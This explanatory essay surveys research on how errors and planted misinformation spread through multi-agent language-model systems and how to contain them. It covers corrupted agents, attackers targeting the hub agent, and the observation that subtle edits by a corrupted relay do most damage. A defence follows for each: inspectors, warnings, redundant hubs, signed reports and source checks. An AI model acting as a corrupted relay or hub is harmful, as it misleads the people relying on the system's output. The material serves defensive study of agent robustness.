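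An error begins to spread when q·τ·ρ(A) is above 1. Here q is the probability that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it before rejecting it, and τ is the average number of times a carrier exposes each neighbour before someone corrects it. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) = k. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, having 16 to 24 neighbours per agent provides enough for the vote while staying below the threshold. If q is above 52% with τ unchanged, no network meets both requirements.

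The conflict disappears if each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours. Adding neighbours then weakens each link proportionally, so the threshold no longer depends on how many neighbours there are. Whether this holds in a language model system depends on how agents send messages. Exposure grows with each added recipient if an agent broadcasts to everyone, but not if it sends a fixed number of messages to randomly chosen agents.

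In a group of this size, crossing the threshold raises the chance of a large cascade only gradually. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted a cascade as an outbreak when at least seven had adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with the threshold quantity at 0.64 and in 19.6% with it at 1.20, so about four out of five errors stayed small even above the threshold.

Niu and colleagues describe their experiment with a real model, grok-4.3, as a test of instruction-following. Each of six agents had a private source labelled as 74% to 90% reliable and a false report from a colleague labelled as 80% reliable. The planted error misled an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours as the number of neighbours rose from two to four to five. But the model always followed the more reliable label, and only two of the six private sources were labelled below 80%. On average, a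 third of the neighbours were therefore bound to adopt the error in every network, and the number misled rose only because there were more neighbours.

### One faulty agent in a team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrupted one agent at a time in six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the role description so that the agent would make subtle mistakes, or had another model insert mistakes into the agent's messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging texts.

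Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent hands its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat ones, where all agents talk to one another. It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent stands above others that discuss the task. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the top agent, which sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job. If they are right, redundancy protected the system, and a hierarchy whose members all do different jobs would lack that protection.

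The comparison is also rough. Each structure is represented by two systems with different roles and sizes. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones ran only the programming task, where faulty agents reduced performance most (by 22.6%, against 4.7% for translation). Both hierarchical systems ran all four tasks, so some of the gap between structures may come from the tasks.

Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three systems improved because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Some systems even did better with an inserted error than without one, because the faulty agent, when asked to fix it, also fixed an older mistake. A relay corrupted to do damage would therefore make only small changes to the message.

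Telling every agent to challenge the messages it received worked well, and so did adding an inspector that corrected each message before the next agent read it. In a linear programming team, a faulty coder cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. Using both repairs raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Program code is a favourable case, because a reader who knows the task can find many bugs in the code itself but can't detect a plausible wrong date from the text alone.

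### A false document in honest hands

An agent that hasn't been corrupted can still mislead other agents if it has read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents debate questions of common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment. They gave one, two or all three agents a misleading passage without telling them that it might be wrong. For comparison, they had the same model answer three times independently, supplied the passage for the same number of answers, and took a majority vote.

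A group with one misinformed member resembles the arrangement of 2f+1 routes with f = 1, so the other members should be able to outvote it. Debate never did significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it did 7 to 12 percentage points worse with all three models tested. Discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade another agent that would have answered independently in a vote.

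The misinformed agent changed other agents' answers more often because it disagreed more often, not because it was more persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, it was no more likely to adopt the other's answer if that agent was misinformed than if it was uninformed. Speaking order also mattered. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

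Debate helped when at least two of the three members had read the passage. With two of the three models, debate then beat the vote on every kind of question, by up to 24 points when the debate itself ended in a vote. But groups in which every member had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer, so these results are for especially misleading passages.

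The simplest defence was a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points with a final vote, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. This agent contributed only after the others had given their answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' inspector corrected messages before other agents read them. It also had no evidence of its own about which claims were false.

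### Predicting the damage from single agents

Testing every possible fault by planting errors in a complete system takes a lot of resources. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that measures each agent separately and calculates how faults would affect the whole system.

REPA runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. A separate model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. REPA uses these scores to estimate how much of a change in earlier messages shows up in each agent's input, and how much of a change in that input shows up in the agent's output. It then multiplies the estimates along each path from the error to the final answer and adds the products. For example, if three agents in a line pass on 90%, 80% and 50% of a change, 36% of it reaches the end.

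This sum counts the finite number of hops in the workflow, so it has a sensible value for a one-way chain, where the cascade criterion gives zero. The full version of REPA uses matrices instead of single percentages because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another.

On new questions, REPA's ranking of conditions by how strongly they responded to errors had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A formula fitted directly from the inserted error to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the direct formula at predicting the strength of each condition's response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26. A designer could use REPA to decide which of several workflows is most fragile, but not to guarantee a particular failure rate.

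The scores also measure how much the content changes, and a changed answer is not necessarily wrong. Yu and colleagues compared several scoring models with a reference. The models agreed well with it on factual errors but less well on two of the other kinds of error, yet the predictions used all four kinds.

REPA can also identify the agent that needs repair by separating the damage an agent adds from the damage it inherits. In an exploratory test with one disabled agent, REPA identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. About 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates.

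In the same experiments, accuracy across six workflows fell by 16 to 27 points on average when every agent received the false information, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. An error in a shared brief therefore does far more damage than the same error in one agent's private notes.

### What an error amplification of 17.2 measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams, in which an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their results. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks.

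The figure is an estimate, based on the text of the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A single agent has the value 1. The ratio of failed tasks is a separate measure, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply that independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times the single agents' rate, and that centralized teams failed 53.7%, or 1.01 times that rate.

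The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of work. Independent agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and the study reports no coordination failures among their errors because they never coordinate. The amplification factor had no significant effect on performance in a statistical model that also included other features of the teams.

"Independent" also has a narrow meaning here. A program joined the agents' answers without comparing them, so the figures don't apply to independent agents whose answers go to a vote. The comparison of factual errors is easier to use. Teams whose members or orchestrator checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Whether checking improved the final result depended on the task. Centralized teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, which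 divides easily into parts, and 50.3% worse at a planning game in which each step depends on the last.

### Should everything pass through a hub?

A hub that reads every report can compare them and stop an error before it spreads. Suppose five workers each make a mistake in 5% of their reports. If a program joins the reports together, the result contains at least one mistake 23% of the time. A hub that catches four mistakes out of five lowers this to 5%. The hub may also add mistakes, but it still reduces the overall error rate if it does so in fewer than about 19% of cases.

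A hub is a good defence against accidents that can corrupt any agent, but not against an attacker who can choose which agent to corrupt. In Xie and colleagues' two star-shaped teams of four, a planted claim reached 100% of agents when it started at the hub and about 10% or 16% when it started at a worker. If each agent is equally likely to be the faulty one, the claim reaches roughly a third of the team on average, compared with 62.5% in a one-way chain of four whose members repeat everything they read. An attacker who can pick a target will pick the hub, which spreads the claim furthest and is also the easiest agent to reach because it reads text from every worker.

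Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared corrupting agents that hand out tasks with corrupting agents that carry them out. One team solved 22.0% of programming problems in the first case and 26.8% in the second, while another solved 25.3% and 29.3%. The direction is plausible, but each difference is only seven or eight problems out of 164.

Some systems have an unplanned hub. In one version of Becker and colleagues' debates, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's decision. When one member was misinformed, a final vote did better than this rule on moral questions for every model, mainly because the misinformed agent spoke last in some debates. A designer who keeps such a rule should at least control who speaks last.

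A hub must also be able to stop messages. Xie and colleagues tested a version of their filter that checked every claim but could not block messages or send them back. Only 3.1% of runs ended without the planted error in the final product, compared with 2.2% with no filter.

A system needs three hubs to survive the corruption of one. Each hub reads all the workers' reports, and an ordinary program takes the majority result. An alternative that uses fewer resources is for workers to sign their reports and the system to deliver them directly to the scheduler, alongside the hub's summary. A corrupted hub can then write a misleading summary, but it can't forge or hide the reports that contradict it. Three hubs are a safeguard only if one misleading message can't fool them all, so hubs that run on the same model with the same instructions may protect the system no better than one.

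## Checking against the source

A hub that can open the contract can read the delivery clause instead of deciding which worker to believe. It can then find the correct date even if every worker reports the same wrong one. The limit that the data processing inequality sets for a chain no longer applies, because a relay that also reads the contract can get the fact in one hop, however inaccurate the earlier relays were.

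Even occasional access stops the decay. Suppose each relay opens the contract with probability s, otherwise works from its predecessor's message, and in both cases alters a yes/no fact with probability ε. On a long chain, the probability that the fact is right settles at

½ + s(1−2ε) / (2·(1 − (1−s)(1−2ε)))

If one relay in ten opens the contract, the fact is right at least 91% of the time at an error rate of 1%, and at least 73% of the time at 5%, however long the chain is. The length hardly matters because the typical message has made only about ten hops since a relay last read the contract. If no relay opens it, both minimums fall to 50%.

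### What a check compares

The writer could catch its own errors by comparing its cover note with the planner's task list. If this check catches four out of five, it lowers the writer's error rate from 5% to 1%. But errors still build up along a long chain, because the check doesn't catch a date that the planner got wrong.

Comparing notes with other writers removes mistakes that they make independently. It doesn't help if they all worked from the same wrong task list.

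Only a comparison with the contract reveals an error that everyone inherited. The writer can misread the clause, so this check has an error rate too, but that rate doesn't grow with the number of hops.

The timing of the check also matters. Singh and Pawar ran the same checking tools either at every handoff of their financial pipeline or only at the end. Checking at every handoff reduced the share of surviving planted errors by 42.2 percentage points, because errors become harder to spot as later agents build on them.

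### A rumor that outruns its corrections

While agents check a message, it keeps travelling. Ben-Eliezer, Mossel and Sudan (2021), in *Information Spread with Error Correction*, model this race as follows:

1. One agent, the source, knows a yes/no fact. The others form a tree below it, and each has one fixed predecessor.
2. The message travels one hop per round. An agent that hears it for the first time picks up the opposite of its predecessor's answer with probability ε.
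3. In every later round, the agent looks at its predecessor's current answer with probability c and adopts it. These checks never introduce errors.

The rumor frontier consists of the agents furthest from the source that have heard anything, and it moves one hop per round. The truth frontier is the end of the unbroken stretch of right answers that begins at the source. Agents within that stretch can never go wrong again, because they can only copy right answers.

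The first agent beyond the truth frontier is wrong. It checks with probability c each round, so this frontier advances by at least c hops per round on average. It sometimes advances several hops at once, because the agents just beyond the corrected one were already right by luck. Ben-Eliezer, Mossel and Sudan proved that these lucky stretches are too short to affect the long-run speed, which is c. The gap between the frontiers therefore grows by 1−c hops per round on average. If agents check every other round on average, after 1,000 rounds the rumor has travelled 1,000 hops and the truth about 500.

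The error rate does not affect this speed. An error rate of ε is equivalent to each agent tossing a fair coin for its answer with probability 2ε when it first hears the rumor. At an error rate of 1%, the rumor travels about 50 hops before the first toss. Every answer beyond that point descends from some toss until corrections from the source arrive. Checks only move the boundaries between stretches of answers outwards, so an agent there that the truth has not reached still holds the result of a coin toss, even if tosses are rare.

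The share of informed agents inside the truth frontier depends on how fast the network grows. With c = ½, half of the informed agents on a long line are inside the frontier and the rest are guessing, so about 75% are right. On a two-dimensional grid, only a quarter are inside and about 62% are right. In a tree with a fan-out of 2, half of the informed agents heard the message in the latest round and another quarter in the round before, so almost none are inside the frontier and accuracy approaches 50%.

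The newest agents have had no time to check the message against the source, and neither had their predecessors when they passed it on. Their accuracy is therefore the same as in a plain chain, however much everyone checks afterwards. At an error rate of 1% per hop, accuracy is 57% after 100 hops but 91% after ten, so the result is alarming only for messages that travel much further than they do in most agent systems today.

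Once the network stops growing, the correct answer spreads through it. In a network 20 hops deep with c = ½, nearly every agent has it after about 40 rounds. This depends on agents checking upstream. If each agent instead compares its answer with that of a randomly chosen informed neighbour, the time to reach consensus in a binary tree of n agents grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

Direct access to the contract does not solve the problem if agents use it too late. Suppose agents in a deep tree with a fan-out of 2 forward the message at once and then open the contract with probability ½ in each later round. At any moment, only a third of the informed agents have opened it. It would be better for one agent in ten to read the contract before forwarding, which would keep accuracy above 91% at an error rate of 1%.

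### Judging an opinion by its age

An agent in this model cannot see where the truth frontier is, but it can look at its own history. Before the truth arrives, stretches of right and wrong answers keep passing through and the agent keeps changing its mind. Afterwards it never changes again. Ben-Eliezer, Mossel and Sudan proved that if an agent first heard the message q rounds ago and the truth has not yet arrived, its longest period without a change is very probably at most of order

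√q · (log q)^1.5

An agent can trust its opinion if that opinion has stayed the same for much longer than this. It needs to know the error rate and the checking rate, but nothing about the network or other agents' opinions.

The rule needs many rounds to be useful, and most agent workflows have only a few. It also requires real checks, because a writer that never reopens the task list will never change its answer either. Even with checks, a model that misreads the same sentence the same way each time will keep giving the same wrong answer.

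### Checking work that builds on other work

Agents may also build on one another's results, for example by adding to a shared code library or knowledge base. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) model this as a cumulative knowledge process in *Is This Correct?*. Each new unit of knowledge builds on one existing unit, and is more likely to build on a unit that others already build on. Each new step is wrong with probability ε, and an error makes everything built on it false as well.

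With probability p, the newcomer checks up to k links back. If it finds a wrong step or a unit already known to be false, it flags every unit on the path from there to itself, and nobody builds on flagged units again. Other branches from the same error stay in use until someone checks them.

In the simplest version, the first unit is false and every later step is correct, so everything rests on a bad source. The outcome depends on how often and how deeply newcomers check:

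- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, checks eventually flag every false unit.
- If p is at most 1/4, the error has a positive chance of surviving forever, however deep the checks are.
- If k is 2, the error can survive at any p below 1.

The outcome for p between 1/4 and 6/7 is an open question. Checks two links deep fail because they remove too little. Once the original error is flagged, such a check succeeds only when the new unit builds directly on the topmost false unit still in use. The check flags that false unit, but the unit's other children remain, each now at the top of its own false branch.

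Frequent checks take a lot of work. With p = 6/7 and k = 5, each newcomer re-examines up to 4.3 earlier units on average, which may take more work than producing the new one. But the work per unit doesn't grow with the size of the collection. Rarer checks can limit the damage without eliminating it. With p = 1/4 and checks 26 links deep, the largest false branch among a million units has about 2,000 members, up to a constant factor.

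Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2023), in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, proved that sufficiently frequent and deep checks also work when units build on several others and when an adversary occasionally adds units. More connections can even help, because they give a new unit more paths back to an error. If every unit builds on at least three others, checks two links deep can be enough.

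They also found that if p is below ε, errors can survive forever at any checking depth, so a team that makes a mistake in 10% of its steps has to check at least 10% of them. If a check catches only some errors, the effective value of p is p times the fraction it catches. Even if every newcomer ran a check that misses one error in five, the effective value would be 0.8, short of 6/7, although elimination may well be possible below 6/7.

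In both papers, a check establishes whether a step is wrong, as running a test on the code or opening the company filing would. Asking another agent whether the step looks right is a much weaker check.

### Giving the original back to later stages

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested source access directly in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Re-derivability is their term for how much of the information a stage needs can be rebuilt from the original problem. Their pipeline solves arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extract the facts, set up the calculation, carry it out and format the answer. Normally, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output.

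Bu and colleagues made the first stage produce a bogus step and a wrong answer. They then gave the original problem back to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, keeping everything else the same. They used 120 problems and four small open models with their reasoning mode switched off. The percentages of right answers were:

| Model | Pipeline, no fault | Pipeline with fault | With fault, problem restored to three stages | One direct call, no fault |
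|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 21% | 60% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 20% | 58% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 19% | 58% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 13% | 37% | 52% |

Restoring the problem raised accuracy under the fault by 23 to 39 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first restored stage, which receives the faulty message. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 21% to 53% with one restored stage and to 60% with two, but a third did not raise it further. The first restoration took about 60 extra tokens per problem in a pipeline that used about 918.

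Bu and colleagues tested whether the extra text alone helped by replacing the words of the restored problem with blanks. With Qwen3-14B, the faulty pipeline then kept 22% of its accuracy, compared with 69% when the words were visible. Both percentages are relative to the pipeline's accuracy with no fault and the problem restored. Giving later stages all the previous outputs, but not the problem, didn't help either, since those outputs included the fault.

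An inspector agent was useful only if it could read the problem. Inspectors with access to the problem did 36 to 61 points better than blind ones. On both Qwen models, the blind inspector didn't change the outcome of a single problem. When there was no fault to find, the blind inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. This also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' inspector repaired most of the damage from a faulty coder, because its prompt included the chat history, which contained the task.

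Some of the gain came from recovering information that was lost by splitting the job into stages, rather than from undoing the fault. With Qwen3-14B and Llama, restoring the original problem helped the healthy pipeline about as much as the faulty one. On Llama, the fault had no detectable effect. Without a fault, the pipeline did worse than one direct call on three of the four models, and its small lead on Phi-4 could be chance. A simpler three-stage pipeline did about as well as the direct call. Bu and colleagues describe the successful repair as effectively a single call, since a stage that has the problem can solve it again.

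These were short problems that any stage could solve alone, but a scheduler that gets back a 200-page contract may not find the clause it needs.

### The case for a single agent

If restoring the source mostly turns a relay back into a solver, it is fair to ask why a designer would use relays at all. Tran and Kiela argue that one agent should do at least as well as a team. Their argument rests on four premises:

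1. The single agent has the full context, meaning everything that any member of the team can see.
2. The team's messages come only from that context, so no member brings in anything new.
3. The single agent can do whatever the team does, by writing the same messages itself and drawing the same conclusion. It has as large a budget for reasoning as the whole team.
4. The agent makes the best possible use of its context.

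Given the first three, some strategy lets the single agent match the team. Whether a real model finds that strategy depends on how well it uses its context, and the theorem assumes it does so perfectly.

Tran and Kiela's error analysis suggests that the two designs have different strengths. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions that required combining several facts. The single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. The single agent tended to win by staying close to the question. When the team won, it had typically considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates.

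Defenders of teams can reject the premise that a single agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that a Qwen3 model received. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but a team working in sequence was clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Heavy corruption can therefore justify a team. And if the records don't fit into one context window, the single agent doesn't have the full context.

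Parallel work is another reason to use a team. In Anthropic's research system, subagents search at the same time, each with its own context window. Anthropic reports that this works especially well for questions with several independent directions. These subagents bring in new information, contrary to the second premise. A single agent could run the same searches one after another, but it would take longer and have to fit all the results into one window.

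Sometimes no single agent is allowed to see everything, for instance because the customer's and the supplier's records are confidential. The agents must then decide what to tell one another. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and limited messages to 64 tokens. The team answered 74 of 100 questions when the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the first agent sent the code beforehand.

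Asking first is a way to access the source through the agent that holds the record. It isn't always necessary, because a compact encoding of the whole manual also fitted within the limit and gave the right answer every time in a sample of 50. A smaller model, Gemma, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first then gave no advantage.

### Reports that guide later reading

An agent that can return to the records needs a different kind of report from one that cannot. Ao and colleagues illustrate this with a service center that must cover twelve appointments but has regular capacity for only eleven. Each appointment may have an outside provider, whose name is in a separate record. A specialist reads each record and may send the coordinator one yes/no answer.

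The answer could be to a question about one provider, such as "Is provider A available?" A yes completes the plan immediately, but a no leaves the availability of all the other providers unknown. The answer could also be to a question about the whole record, such as "Is any provider available?" After a yes, the coordinator knows that opening this record will complete the plan, but not yet which provider is available.

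The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 appointments with a shortage of one. Each appointment has an outside provider with probability 10%, and that provider is equally likely to be any of 100 names. By Ao and colleagues' formulas, reports about particular providers complete the plan immediately about 10% of the time, but the coordinator needs about nine further reads on average and up to 100 in the worst case. Reports about whether anyone is available never complete the plan immediately, but they never require more than one read. A designer who judged reports by how often they allowed an immediate answer would therefore choose the kind that needs more reads on average.

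For a broad class of such problems, Ao and colleagues proved that each specialist needs only one of two kinds of report, either naming the most likely options or showing whether anything is available. The best plan often mixes the two. In a case with 128 tasks and a shortage of 32, giving 44 specialists the availability report and the rest the naming report required 24.1 reads on average, compared with 32.0 or 34.6 when using only one kind.

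They also tested whether reviewing a plan can replace further reading. Using only the reports, language model agents proposed assignments for eight cases and got five right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, and a reviewer that could open the records got all eight right, with an average of 2.25 extra reads. The first reviewer could not have done better from the reports alone.

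For the contract, the planner might write "delivery date: 12 March, clause 7; extensions: see clause 9". The scheduler can act on the date at once and check clause 9 if the supplier asks for more time.

### Quotations, links and provenance

Designers can keep the source within reach in several ways:

| What accompanies the message | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A verbatim quotation | Extra tokens at every hop | A relay rewords it or leaves out an exception |
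| A link to the stored record | A read for every agent that follows it | Nobody opens it, or the record has changed |
| Provenance, a reference for each claim | Extra work to attach and check the references | The passage does not support the claim |

A quotation is useful when the exact words matter, as with "must" and "should", but a model asked to copy text may not copy it exactly. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026), a small experiment with a model on a laptop, reports nine exact copies in nine attempts when the text followed a marker on a bare line, and none in nine when the same text was in quotation marks or in a JSON field. In another test, the model changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory.

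Letting the model choose the passage and a program copy it is safer. Chu and Shen's agents selected the identifiers of facts, and a program inserted the values. An agent could still pick the wrong fact or omit one, but it couldn't change a value. A program can also search the contract for every quotation and reject any it doesn't find, which catches invented quotations but not selective ones.

Links take up less room than quotations and give access to the context that quotations leave out. A miscopied link usually doesn't work, so the error is easier to notice than an altered quotation. But following links costs money. If the contract has 20,000 tokens and three later agents each read all of it, they read 60,000 tokens in total, compared with 150 for a 50-token quotation. A link to the specific clause gives most of the benefit and costs little more than the quotation. The link should also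 identify the version, so that all the agents read the same text.

Provenance links each claim to its evidence, so an agent can check one doubtful date without rereading everything. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, a secondary account of Anthropic's system, describes a separate citation agent that reads the finished report and the source documents and attaches a web address to each claim. According to the account, the lead agent would otherwise have to reconstruct the addresses from memory, because the subagents' summaries have condensed them by then.

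A citation agent that adds references at the end looks for a passage that supports each claim, which may not be the passage the claim came from. If two documents give different dates, the agent may find support for the wrong date. Relays can avoid this problem by attaching a reference when they first read a fact, if a program then carries the reference along unchanged. Either way, the reference makes checking easier, but someone still has to compare the claim with the passage.

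### When the source is wrong

Suppose the parties agreed on 19 March and someone typed "12 March" into the contract. Every agent that checks the contract will confirm the wrong date. If one relay has kept 19 March from an earlier email, a check against the contract will replace it with the wrong date. Quotations, links and references will all point to the same error, and a valid signature proves only who signed the text.

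In effect, the contract is itself a relay, one hop from what the parties agreed. The data processing inequality applies at that hop too, so rereading the contract can't undo a mistake made there. The experiments in this section don't cover this case. Bu and colleagues always restored a correct problem, and Ao and colleagues assume the records are accurate and don't change.

The cumulative knowledge process recovers from a false first unit because anyone who examines that unit can tell it is false. That assumption is realistic for a program that fails a test. A wrong date in a contract may look normal, so an agent needs other evidence, such as a weekday that doesn't match, an amendment or the email in which the parties settled the date. A second record must have a separate origin, since a calendar entry copied from the contract would repeat the error. If two records disagree, the system needs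 a rule for which one takes precedence, or a person who can ask the parties.

Provenance is most useful after someone has found the mistake. If each message records which clause and version its date came from, a program can find every task list, cover note and booking that relied on the wrong date. Without those references, the agents would have to search for "12 March" and would miss anything they had calculated from it, such as a reminder set for the week before.
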